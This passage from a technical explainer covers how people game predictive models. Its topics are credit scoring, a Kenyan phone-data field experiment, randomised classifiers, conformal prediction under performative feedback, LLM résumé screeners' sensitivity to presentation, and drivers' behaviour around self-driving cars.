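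A cutoff of 0.8 has two drawbacks. To set it, the lender must know how far applicants can move. If they could move only 0.1, the cutoff would exclude everyone with a true score between 0.6 and 0.7. Some qualified applicants also have to game the score to get loans they deserve. Suppose the cost of moving is proportional to the distance, and moving 0.2 costs as much as the loan is worth to the applicant. Half of the qualified applicants must move, and they spend an average of half the loan's value to do it.

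### Gaming and real improvement

Some applicants respond to a score by becoming better borrowers. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) contrasts two models of how applicants respond. In the model by Hardt and colleagues, applicants change their features but not their true outcome, while in a later model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan they can change both. Buying books without reading them is gaming, while studying for an entrance exam is improvement if the pupil learns something useful.

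Gaming and improvement affect calibration differently. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, point out that methods for handling changed data commonly assume that the mix of features changes while the outcome for any given features stays the same. Improvement can leave this assumption intact, but gaming breaks it, so a score of 0.6 no longer corresponds to the same chance of repayment.

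Suppose the applicants between 0.4 and 0.6 pay off old debts, which raises their true chance of repaying to 60%. The lender again gives loans to 60% of applicants. The repayment rate among borrowers falls from 80% to 73%, because the new borrowers are less reliable than the old ones. But 73% is also the borrowers' mean score, and the score is calibrated at every value. A lender that watched only defaults could easily mistake the drop for gaming. It would do better to compare repayment with the stated probability among people just above the cutoff.

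Applicants' responses can mix gaming and real improvement. If half of the increase in each applicant's score is genuine, people at 0.6 repay 55% of the time. The result is the same if paying off debts raises half of them to a 60% chance of repaying and does nothing for the rest. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models this kind of uncertainty by letting gaming and improvement differ in cost and in how reliably they work. It argues that a firm should encourage unqualified people to improve but still let qualified people game the rule if their features understate how qualified they are. The cutoff of 0.8 relies on gaming by such people.

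One proposed safeguard is to score only features that cause the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that causal features keep the error within a limit when the data change. But the institution has to give up any feature that predicts well without being a cause, and it has to know which features are causes. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that institutions often lack this knowledge, and proposes a model that does not require sorting features into causal and non-causal beforehand. In that model, which applicants game the scoring rule depends on the classifier the institution deploys.

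### Paying people in Kenya to game a score

Until recently, researchers studied these problems mostly in theory. Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on review spam from a Brazilian social network, but they modelled the spammers' costs instead of measuring them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of a 2020 paper by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, reports a field experiment in which people could earn money by misleading a classifier.

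The setting resembled digital credit, in which lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to characteristics such as income and intelligence, as predicted from phone use. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of each person's calls, texts, movements and app use. Each week, the app gave each participant one of three kinds of task:

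1. In control weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did. These weeks showed their normal behaviour.
2. In simple challenges, they earned or lost money for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (12 US cents) for every incoming call. These weeks showed how easily people could change each behaviour.
3. In complex challenges, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly chose between an ordinary rule and one that allowed for gaming, and decided at random who would see the formula.

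The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. If the app pays β cents per action and the cost parameter is c, the participant does β/c more actions than usual. The estimated c was 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. At one cent per action, a participant would send about 29 more texts, make two more calls or receive one more call per week. The direct measurements were noisy. For texts sent, the raw estimate was 24.5 more texts for each cent paid, with a standard error of 16.

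People also differed in how easily they could game the scoring rule. A participant at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as one at the 10th. These differences cause most of the loss in accuracy. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the developer could subtract a constant from every score and the predictions would be just as accurate. When some send 20 and others 40, the developer can no longer tell from the count who normally texts more. Gaming can even improve predictions if the people who game most easily are the ones the institution is looking for.

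The ordinary rule was a LASSO, a linear regression that keeps only the most useful features. For income, it added 0.625 cents per call made and 0.065 cents per text received, and subtracted 0.395 cents per text sent. The gaming-aware rule kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.542 cents, but cut the penalty for texts sent to 0.107 cents. It also replaced texts received with texts sent or received in the evening, which people found somewhat harder to change.

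The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the weekly payments across all the characteristics in the experiment.

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Gaming-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's prediction for a disclosed formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual result, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual result, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. A lender that disclosed the formula and also switched to the gaming-aware rule would see its error rise by only 9.3%. With both formulas disclosed, the gaming-aware rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

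Past data gave a poor estimate of the ordinary rule's error, which was 27% higher after disclosure than in the control weeks. The model of people's behaviour was better at finding rules that would hold up than at predicting how badly others would fail. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the gaming-aware rule, close to the actual $4.13, but its prediction of $7.78 for the ordinary rule was far too high.

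The 11% gain probably overstates the benefit for a typical score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially, which tends to select cases that are sensitive to gaming. Phone use was also a weak predictor, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. But participants faced each formula for only a week at a time, and regular borrowers might learn to game it better.

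The researchers also simulated periodic retraining, the usual industry practice, in a case they designed to make gaming matter a great deal. The first rule had a mean squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. After retraining on the gamed data, the error was 1.9 on the new training data and about 1,500 in use. The retrained rule penalised the feature that people had been inflating, so they stopped inflating it, and the next retraining restored its weight. The rules were still alternating after 1,000 rounds, and each looked accurate on the data used to fit it. The gaming-aware rule had an error of about 7 both on its training data and in use.

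A simpler precaution is to drop every feature that people can easily change. In the researchers' simulations, this made the rules harder to game but discarded useful information and sometimes made predictions worse. Measuring how hard each feature is to game may not require a large experiment, however. When 171 people guessed how Kenyans would respond to payments, their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Yet in simulations, a rule based on the guesses predicted income substantially better than the ordinary rule and predicted intelligence about equally well.

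### Hiding or randomising the rule

Hiding the formula worked well in Kenya, where the ordinary rule's error was only 3% higher than in the control weeks. Participants who didn't know the formula often guessed it wrong, and 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against the direction that the rule rewarded, while 75% went in the rewarded direction among those who saw the formula.

However, the experiment mostly measured how people reacted to a formula, and secrecy is more vulnerable to people adapting over time. The researchers made sure that nobody faced a hidden formula after seeing a disclosed one for the same characteristic, but lenders cannot control what applicants learn. Björkegren and colleagues describe a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying one lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Hardt and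 colleagues warn that details can leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

Secrecy can also undo the benefit of anticipating gaming. Suppose the lender raises its cutoff to 0.8 without announcing it, and applicants still believe it is 0.6. Those with true scores between 0.6 and 0.8 see no reason to game their scores, so the lender rejects half of the people it wanted.

Another option is to publish a set of rules and their probabilities, then draw one at random for each decision, as Geary and Gouk (2025) study in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*. Applicants who satisfy only one of two equally likely rules get half the usual benefit, so they are willing to spend only half as much on satisfying it. The best random mixture can never do worse than the best single rule, because an institution can give one rule a probability of 100%.

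In the lending example, suppose the lender tosses a coin to choose between cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.6 then gives an even chance of a loan, so applicants will raise their scores by at most 0.1 to reach it. A score of 0.8 raises the chance from half to certain, so again only applicants within 0.1 will move to reach it. Applicants at 0.6 then repay 55% of the time and those at 0.8 repay 75% of the time. The gap between score and repayment is five percentage points, half the gap with either cutoff alone. But the lender gives loans to 5% of all applicants who don't qualify and refuses another 5% who do, while the fixed cutoff of 0.8 makes neither mistake.

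Randomising between rules improves decisions when no single rule can separate the groups well. In one of Geary and Gouk's examples, unqualified applicants form a ring around a cluster of qualified ones, and each available rule accepts a strip of fixed shape. The best single rule misclassifies 43% of people after gaming, and an even mixture of two such rules misclassifies 34%. On three real datasets with simulated gaming, mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming was moderately hard, and adding more trees helped little. The benefit disappears at the extremes, which makes sense because applicants can satisfy both rules when gaming is very easy and don't game at all when it is very hard.

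Geary and Gouk also compared randomising with hiding a single fixed rule. Hiding could work better while applicants acted alone, but it lost its advantage once they pooled a few observations. Randomising kept its advantage because past decisions do not help anyone predict the next draw. Applicants who can reapply might still defeat it. If the lender tossed a new coin each time, someone with a score of 0.6 would have an 87.5% chance of getting a loan within three attempts. The lender could prevent this by keeping the same draw for each applicant, though two people with identical records would still get different decisions.

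### Job applications written for software

Job candidates also change how they present themselves when they expect software to judge them. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) reports twelve studies, with more than 13,000 participants, in which people systematically changed their behaviour when AI assessed them. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works, people try to seem more analytical and less intuitive because they believe AI values this most. Like the Kenyans who didn't know the formula, they are guessing at the rule. If the guess is wrong, the change may not help them, but it still makes their answers less informative.

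Language models that screen résumés can change their choice of candidate when only the presentation changes. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, gave models pairs of invented candidates and varied the wording, layout and polish of their résumés without changing the evidence of competence. Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the most valid judgements of the six model set-ups tested, reversed 29.6% of its choices, and Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. Both are small models from 2024, so stronger ones may be more consistent. Because the researchers made the changes themselves, the rates show how exposed the screeners are to this tactic but not how often applicants use it.

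Language models also make it much easier to write a convincing application. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studies applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short contracts. Tailoring an application to the job signalled a worker's ability before language models came into wide use, but became a far less informative signal afterwards.

In the lending example, this is like letting applicants raise their scores by any amount without effort. Everyone with a true score below 0.6 would then apply with exactly 0.6, and they would repay 30% of the time. Raising the cutoff would not help, because applicants could raise their scores to match. The lender would need a feature that is still hard to change. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that employers on Freelancer did something similar, giving less weight to cover letters and more to past work on the platform. The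 loss of information could be worse where employers have no such record.

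## Prediction intervals for credit default when borrowers adapt

A lender can state its uncertainty about a borrower as a prediction set, which lists the outcomes the lender considers plausible ("repays", "defaults" or both). Prediction sets are the equivalent of prediction intervals for yes-or-no outcomes. A set that contains both outcomes is always correct, but it is useless to the lender.

Suppose a model predicts every applicant's exact probability of default, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For 90% coverage, split conformal prediction includes an outcome in the prediction set whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 31.6%. Applicants with a default probability below 31.6% get the set "repays", those above 68.4% get "defaults", and the 37% in between get both.

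Now every applicant lowers her predicted default probability by 0.3, or to zero if it was below 0.3, without becoming more likely to repay. Overall coverage falls from 90% to 81%. Among people who default, it falls from 90% to 62%, while people who repay are almost always covered. If the applicants had actually become safer, overall coverage would have risen to 94.5%.

A lender can plan for such responses before release, feel its way towards them in small steps, or retrain until they settle down.

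### Planning for the worst alteration

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, calibrate on old records but treat each past applicant as if she had already tried to game the model. For 90% coverage, the lender takes these steps:

1. List the alterations that applicants might make to their features, including no alteration.
2. Apply every alteration on the list to each of n past applicants, and keep the largest error the model makes on her.
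3. Sort these largest errors and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new applicant, include every outcome whose error, given the features she presents, is no larger than that.

The new applicant's set is guaranteed to contain her true outcome with a probability of at least 90%, whichever alteration on the list she makes. The proof applies the ranking argument for split conformal prediction to the largest errors instead of the ordinary ones. It requires that the new applicant was exchangeable with the past ones before she altered anything.

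If the lender in the example lists two possibilities, no change and a 0.3 drop in predicted default probability, the procedure includes any outcome with a probability of at least 12.8%. When every applicant then lowers their predicted default probability by 0.3, coverage is 91% instead of 81%. But the share of applicants who get a set with both outcomes rises from 37% to 57%.

This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, but a lender has only one, so Csillag and colleagues also prove a version for a single sample. With 1,000 independent calibration cases, the lender can be 95% confident that its coverage is at least 86.1%.

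The lender can build the list from assumed costs and benefits, as in the strategic classification game, or from a simulator that alters each applicant in many small steps, where more steps represent more effort. Either way, the method assumes that the outcome does not change, which Csillag and colleagues call restrictive but typical of the field. This assumption rules out the case where a borrower defaults because a poor score raised her interest rate.

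### Loosening a cutoff in small steps

A lender can loosen its approval rule gradually and watch what happens, rather than list in advance how borrowers might adapt. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that automatically approves applicants whose predicted probability of default is below a cutoff and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The lender limits risk, for example by requiring that no more than 10% of all applicants be approved automatically and then default.

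It must also choose a guard rate, τ. This is its estimate of the most that the risk could rise, per unit of change in the cutoff, because people respond to the change. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Start with a cutoff so strict that the system approves nobody, which makes the risk zero.
2. Collect n outcomes under the current cutoff.
3. For each looser cutoff, add up the risk it would have had on these data, a margin for sampling error, and τ times the change in the cutoff.
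4. Move to the loosest cutoff for which this total is within the limit.
5. Repeat until a move is smaller than a preset minimum, then stop.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.20 and the limit is 10%. On the current data, a cutoff of 0.25 gives a risk of 6%. The sampling margin is 1%, and with τ = 0.6 the guard adds 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%. The total is 10%, so the lender raises the cutoff to 0.25 and no further. A lender that ignored people's responses would have kept raising it until the risk on the current data reached 9%.

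The risk after a move can differ from the risk on the current data because of sampling error and because people respond to the new cutoff. The margin allows for sampling error, and the guard allows for people's response as long as τ is at least the true rate of response. Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the lender chooses, such as 90%, the risk stays within the limit at every cutoff along the way and ends within a chosen tolerance of it. If n is too small for that tolerance, the procedure stays at the starting cutoff.

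Mahrous and Di Pietro, whose method retrains the model, object that controlling a risk does not in general give a prediction set that covers the true outcome. It does if the loss is 1 when the outcome falls outside the set and 0 when it falls inside, because the risk is then the share of outcomes missed. Li and colleagues say this loss fits their setting, but their theorem assumes a loss that changes continuously with the cutoff. They also tested other losses, not this one, so applying their method to coverage is plausible but untested.

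### When retraining converges

Neither of these procedures changes the model itself. Lenders commonly retrain theirs, and in 2020 Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which repeated retraining leads to a single stable model:

L × β / γ < 1

Here L is the sensitivity under the Wasserstein distance. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best fit, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change. If the deployed model is a distance d from the stable model, its data are at most L × d from the stable model's data. The best fit to those data is then at most (L × β / γ) × d from the stable model. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most L × β / γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if L × β / γ is below 1.

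For the tourist board's squared error, β/γ is 1 and L is 0.5, which is why the gap in its forecasts halved each time. The gap never reaches exactly zero, so in practice developers stop when the updates are small enough, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain.

Whether retraining appears to converge can depend on the distance used to define L. If every extra 1,000 visitors in the forecast attracted another 2,000, L would be 2 under the Wasserstein distance, and each retraining would move the forecast further from the stable value. Under total variation, L would be about 0.8 for the same market, which wrongly suggests that retraining converges. Mahrous and Di Pietro define L by total variation and reuse the convergence condition. This is safe if no two data points can be more than 1 apart, as with a yes-or-no outcome and fixed features, but not for outcomes such as attendance.

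A small L is not enough either. Suppose a lender can predict repayment or default for a type of borrower, or refer them to a reviewer. A wrong prediction costs 1 and a referral costs 0.45. These borrowers default 60% of the time after a prediction of repayment, 50% after a referral and 40% after a prediction of default. If the three options sit at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale, L is only 0.2. Referral is stable because, at the 50% default rate that follows it, either prediction would cost an average of 0.5, more than the 0.45 for a referral. But a lender that starts by predicting repayment sees 60% default, switches to predicting default, sees 40% default and switches back, repeating the cycle forever.

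This example contradicts one of Mahrous and Di Pietro's results. They state that the version of their method for a finite list of models converges if L is below 1, the loss is bounded, and there is a clear gap between the best model and the others. The lender's three options meet those conditions, but the lender still cycles among them. Their main method is not affected, because it requires a loss with the right curvature.

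Approval cutoffs cause a different problem because a tiny change in a score can flip a decision and change the response abruptly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall a simple case in which the outcome is 1 after a forecast of up to 0.5 and 0 after a higher one. No forecast is stable, and retraining on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1. Retraining on all the data so far gives forecasts of 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, which converge to 0.5.

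Farina and Perdomo prove that this kind of convergence is general. If a learning method does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model in hindsight, then picking at random among the models it produced is stable on average, however people respond. As with Perdomo's randomised forecasts, each single forecast can still be badly wrong. Here it is off by about 0.5, so a valid interval would have to run from 0 to 1.

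Developers can also change the learning method so that it reacts less to new data. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) presents a method that converges if the user sets one of its parameters appropriately. Penalizing large forecasts has a similar effect, but it can make the forecasts too low. In the market where each extra 1,000 visitors in the forecast attracts 2,000 people, a strong enough penalty makes retraining settle at a forecast of 2,000 visitors, while 8,000 turn up.

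### Coverage near the stable model

Mahrous and Di Pietro first retrain and then calibrate:

1. Deploy the current model, collect new records, retrain, and repeat until the starting model no longer has much influence.
2. Continue for more rounds and average the parameters of the models from these later rounds, which reduces sampling noise.
3. Deploy the averaged model and collect fresh records under it.
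4. Use split conformal prediction on the fresh records to set the intervals or sets.

They want 90% coverage on the data that the stable model would produce. The averaged model will differ from the stable one by a small distance, e.

The calibration records come from the averaged model's deployment, so coverage on that model's data is at least 90%. Under the bound from the first section, moving to the stable model's data lowers coverage by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is at most L × e by the definition of L. Coverage on the stable model's data is therefore at least 90% − L × e, or 85% when L = 0.5 and e = 0.1.

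The lender gets the full 90% coverage, whether or not the model is stable, as long as the averaged model stays in use and people keep responding to it the same way. The L × e term matters to a lender that expects to end up at the stable model. Mahrous and Di Pietro focus on that case because they assume developers keep retraining until the system settles.

### The threshold at L = 1

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both 90% coverage at the stable model and a useful prediction set for every population. Their proof compares two populations that are almost impossible to tell apart but need opposite prediction sets.

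Suppose all borrowers look alike, so the lender's model is a single forecast of the default rate. In the first population, the actual default rate is always 0.1 percentage points above the forecast, up to a ceiling of 99.9%. In the second, it is always 0.1 points below, down to a floor of 0.1%. In both, raising the forecast by one point raises the default rate by at most one point, so L is 1.

The first population's only stable forecast is 99.9%, where the only useful set with 90% coverage is "defaults". The second population's only stable forecast is 0.1%, where the only useful set is "repays". But a lender that forecasts 50% needs about a quarter of a million borrowers to distinguish a default rate of 50.1% from one of 49.9%. Forecasts near 0% or 100% would separate the populations faster, but however many records the lender has, the gap could be too small to detect. The lender must then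 either risk the wrong set or give everyone a set with both outcomes.

In simulations of such pairs, Mahrous and Di Pietro's method failed in every run with at least 5,000 records, nearly always by returning both outcomes. More data did not help, because the simulations made the two populations more alike as the number of records grew.

This worst-case result shows that any given procedure fails on some strongly reacting populations. Others are easy to handle. For example, suppose the default rate is 12.5% minus 1.5 times the forecast, for forecasts up to 8%. Then L is 1.5, so ordinary retraining would move away from the stable forecast. But a lender that knows the response is linear could try forecasts of 4% and 6%, see default rates of 6.5% and 3.5%, and calculate that a forecast of 5% would be correct. The set "repays" then has 95% coverage.

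Even the two difficult populations do little harm in the short run. A forecast of 90% leads to a default rate of 90.1% or 89.9%, so a lender that stopped retraining there could use the set "defaults" with almost exactly 90% coverage. The lender cannot tell where endless retraining would lead, but moving from 50% to 0% or 100% would take about 500 rounds. Because the default rate stays so close to the forecast, the result does not contradict Perdomo's proof that calibrated forecasts are possible however people respond. As Mahrous and Di Pietro point out, calibrated probabilities do not guarantee a useful prediction set.

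The value L = 1 has no meaning until we define the distance between models. Here, the distance is the difference between two forecasts. If we defined it as twice that difference, L would be 0.5 for the same two populations, and they would be just as hard to tell apart.

Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example has the same feature. Only the approval cutoff changes, and L is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes that chance by 10 percentage points and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is 0.1. If the same lender uses scores from 0 to 100, L is 0.001. The product L × e is the same on both scales, but L itself depends on the scale, so a lender cannot conclude that it is safe just because its L is below 1.

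### How much more data a lender needs

Below the threshold, feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose borrowers default at a rate of 5% plus L times the forecast. The stable forecast is 5% / (1 − L), which is 10% when L is 0.5. If the true base rate is 6%, the stable forecast is 12%, so a one-point error in the base rate becomes a two-point error in the stable forecast. With L = 0.9, it would become a ten-point error.

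Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. To offset a tenfold magnification, the lender must measure the base rate ten times as precisely, which takes 100 times as many records. The number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with a population that does not react, the lender needs 4 times as many records at L = 0.5, about 11 times as many at 0.7 and 100 times as many at 0.9.

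Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no procedure that returns useful sets can avoid this growth in the worst case, and that their own comes close to this limit when the loss is well behaved. In their simulations, which used normally distributed outcomes and L between 0 and 0.7, bringing coverage within two percentage points of its target took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 records. A lender would therefore need 2.6 times as many records at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 6.3 times as many at L = 0.7. These increases are smaller than in the theory because the 97 does not grow with L. The theoretical 100-fold increase at L = 0.9 lies outside the range they fitted.

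### Tests on real records with simulated borrowers

All three groups tested their methods on real credit records but simulated the borrowers' responses. No applicant in these datasets knew about the models or reacted to them. The tests therefore show whether each method works if borrowers behave as its designers assumed, but not whether they do.

Csillag and colleagues used records of credit card customers in Taiwan and simulated how customers might change their features to make the model less confident that they would default. In one simulation, customers weighed the benefit of each change against its cost. In the other, they searched at random for improvements in small steps. The researchers tested an ordinary model and one retrained ten times on the altered features. They aimed for 90% coverage under every simulated alteration at once.

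| Model | Simulated response | Standard conformal coverage | Strategic conformal coverage | Average increase in set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Benefit against cost | 77% | 90% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary | Random search | 74% | 91% | 0.41 |
| Retrained | Benefit against cost | 75% | 90% | 0.39 |
| Retrained | Random search | 78% | 91% | 0.32 |

With retraining alone, standard conformal prediction still covered only 75% to 78% of outcomes. The extra coverage required larger prediction sets, with an average increase of 0.46 outcomes per set. Since there are only two possible outcomes, this is as if 46 in every 100 customers went from a set with one outcome to a set with both. Credit was one of the milder cases. On a dataset of spam emails, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell to 15% with an ordinary model.

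Li and colleagues used Give Me Some Credit, a dataset from the competition website Kaggle with about 150,000 borrowers, of whom about 10,000 became seriously delinquent. They trained a simple model to predict delinquency and simulated applicants who lowered their predicted probability by 0.3 whenever that was enough to get them approved. Each step used 2,000 records. The limit on risk was 30%, with a tolerance of 8.2 points and a required success rate of 90%.

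For this simulation, the researchers could calculate that the rate of response was at most 1.38. With τ = 2, safely above that limit, the final risk fell within the target range in almost every run. The same was true with τ = 1, across 1,000 runs that each split the data differently. The guarantee required this in only 90% of runs, so the method was more conservative than necessary.

The 30% limit was loose. The researchers had balanced the data so that about 43% of applicants were delinquent, so a lender that approved everyone would have had a risk of only 43%. In a second test, they kept the real delinquency rate of 6.4%, gave each delinquency a random cost between 0 and 1, and limited the average of the worst 10% of losses to 0.25. This required 10,000 records per step and a tolerance of 0.12, almost half the limit. The final risk again stayed within the allowed range.

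Mahrous and Di Pietro used the same Kaggle dataset and varied how strongly the simulated borrowers manipulated their features. As manipulation increased, coverage fell well below 90% for intervals calibrated on the original records but stayed close to 90% with their method. Its intervals also became much wider, which accounts for part of the improvement.

### When the lender's assumptions are wrong

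Strategic conformal prediction depends on its list of alterations. In the example at the start of this section, a lender that planned for a drop of 0.1 would have 84% coverage if applicants managed 0.3, only three points better than with no planning. Similarly, when Csillag and colleagues varied the simulated effort, coverage held if people made less effort than the lender had planned for and generally failed if they made more. The exception was when the lender had planned for so much effort that further steps hardly changed anything.

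Csillag and colleagues also prove a bound for lists that omit the true alteration. Coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between the features people present and those predicted by the closest alteration on the list. This bound is useless if the alterations are exact rules. Predicting a drop of 0.10 when the true drop is 0.11 gives the largest possible distance, 1, although coverage barely changes. They therefore recommend adding randomness to the alterations. Their retrained model produced smaller prediction sets than the ordinary one, but it also depended more on having the right list.

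The other two methods depend on knowing how strongly people respond. Li and colleagues suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the field, and Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments. But L is the largest response across all pairs of models. A pilot that compares two models can show that L is at least 0.8, say, but it cannot rule out a stronger response for another pair. A lender that underestimates L will collect too few records, since L = 0.8 requires 25 times the usual number and L = 0.9 requires 100 times.

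Guessing τ too low was less serious in Li and colleagues' simulation, where the final risk stayed within the limit at τ = 0.5. Failures first exceeded the permitted 10% at some value between 0.5 and 0.2. The calculated maximum of 1.38 applied to the worst pair of cutoffs, and the procedure never had to make a move that bad. This result doesn't justify choosing a low τ, because another population might respond most strongly at the cutoffs the lender tries. A high τ is safe but slows the procedure by making every step smaller.

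Mahrous and Di Pietro's method gives no overall protection while the system settles, which can take a long time. With 10,000 records in total, their formulas require 29 deployments with 344 records each when L × β / γ is 0.5, and 177 deployments with 56 records each when it is 0.9. A lender can't retrain until loans are repaid or default, so if that takes a year, 29 deployments would take 29 years. Meanwhile, the lender could recalibrate each new model on the previous round's records. The shortfall in coverage would then be at most L times the size of the latest update, though early updates may be large.

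Li and colleagues' procedure protects borrowers and lenders starting with the first deployment, but it approves very few people automatically at the start. It also never tightens the cutoff. If a recession raised the default rate halfway through, the procedure would stop loosening the cutoff but would keep one that had become too generous.

Both methods that learn from deployment also require an outcome for every applicant, but lenders observe defaults only among people who received a loan. When Li and colleagues' system starts by approving nobody, every observed outcome comes from someone a human reviewer approved, and these people are probably safer than the applicants the system will approve later. The simulations avoid this problem because the dataset includes an outcome for everyone.

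## How drivers and pedestrians behave around self-driving cars

Researchers had to simulate the borrowers in the credit tests, but they can watch real people respond to self-driving cars. Waymo opened a self-driving taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022.

A self-driving car must predict what the people around it will do, including how likely the driver in the next lane is to pull in ahead and how much room that driver will leave. A developer can fit these predictions to recordings of people driving among other human drivers. Road users see only how the car behaves, not its predictions. If it always gives way, they may take chances with it that they wouldn't take with a human driver, which would make the predictions wrong.

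### A game of chicken

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) summarises a game-theoretic argument that appeared in print in 2018. He compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars even when the law gives them priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. They can expect a self-driving car that obeys the law and avoids risks to stop, so they can safely step out in front of it as long as it has enough distance to brake.

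Suppose a pedestrian would accept a one-in-a-million risk of an accident to avoid waiting. She waits for a human driver if one in 10,000 would fail to stop, but crosses in front of a self-driving car if she believes that it always stops. A model fitted to recordings of human traffic would predict with great confidence that she will wait for the self-driving car too.

The argument holds only if people can recognise self-driving cars, a caveat Millard-Ball gives in The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*. If the pedestrian can't tell which cars are self-driving, her risk is one in 10,000 multiplied by the share of cars driven by humans. She would keep waiting until more than 99% of cars drove themselves.

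Millard-Ball expects the main drawback to be delay. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares the situation to a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". He adds that self-driving cars might cut in front of each other, since the other car can be relied on to brake. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving more streets over to pedestrians.

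### Experiments with drivers

Millard-Ball's argument is a thought experiment, but several groups have tested whether drivers behave this way. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a field test on a quiet road in the Netherlands. The researchers disguised a Toyota Prius as a self-driving car with a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side. The same professional driver drove it in every run, with and without the disguise.

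Each of the eighteen men waited at the roadside in his own car while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand when he would no longer pull out in front of it. His critical gap was the time the Prius still needed to reach him at that moment. A smaller critical gap means he would take a greater risk, though nobody pulled out during the test.

Critical gaps were significantly smaller when the Prius seemed to be driving itself (p = 0.001), even before the researchers had described how it would behave. Partway through the experiment, nine participants read that the car avoided risks and predicted other road users accurately. Their average critical gap with the disguised car then fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds, or about 14 metres of road at that speed. Another eight read that the car might miss changes in its surroundings, and their average fell only slightly, from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds.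 Participants said they felt safe because they could see a driver in the car. The two groups' averages already differed by about two seconds before they read anything, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much the description mattered.

Participants came closer to the disguised Prius only when they were in front of it, not when they were following it. After overtaking, they pulled back in about 1.7 seconds ahead of the disguised car if they had read nothing about it, and 1.3 seconds ahead if they had read the favourable description. Soni and colleagues suggest that drivers take more risks when the self-driving car is behind them because they expect it to keep a safe distance.

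In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* (2019), Trende, Unni and colleagues put 17 drivers in a simulator and told them that the self-driving cars were programmed to avoid collisions, but all the simulated cars drove the same way. At each junction, drivers could either wait for all the traffic to pass or merge into a gap so small that the next car would have to brake. In one block, drivers earned extra money for finishing within a time limit.

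| | Merged in front of a self-driving car | Merged in front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| With a time limit | 89.0% | 69.4% |
| Without a time limit | 27.1% | 34.1% |

With the time limit, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Without it, drivers were slightly less likely to merge in front of a self-driving car, but the difference was only six decisions out of 85 and could easily be due to chance.

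Other experiments found little or no effect. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) had 30 drivers in a simulator decide whether to overtake a slow car while another car approached from ahead. In half of the trials, an experimenter sat at a second simulator and pretended to drive the oncoming car. Over 3,438 decisions, drivers were no more willing to overtake when they thought the oncoming car was automated. A large average effect is unlikely. If drivers overtook half the time when they thought a human was driving the oncoming car, the data are compatible with an increase to about 53% at most when they thought it was automated.

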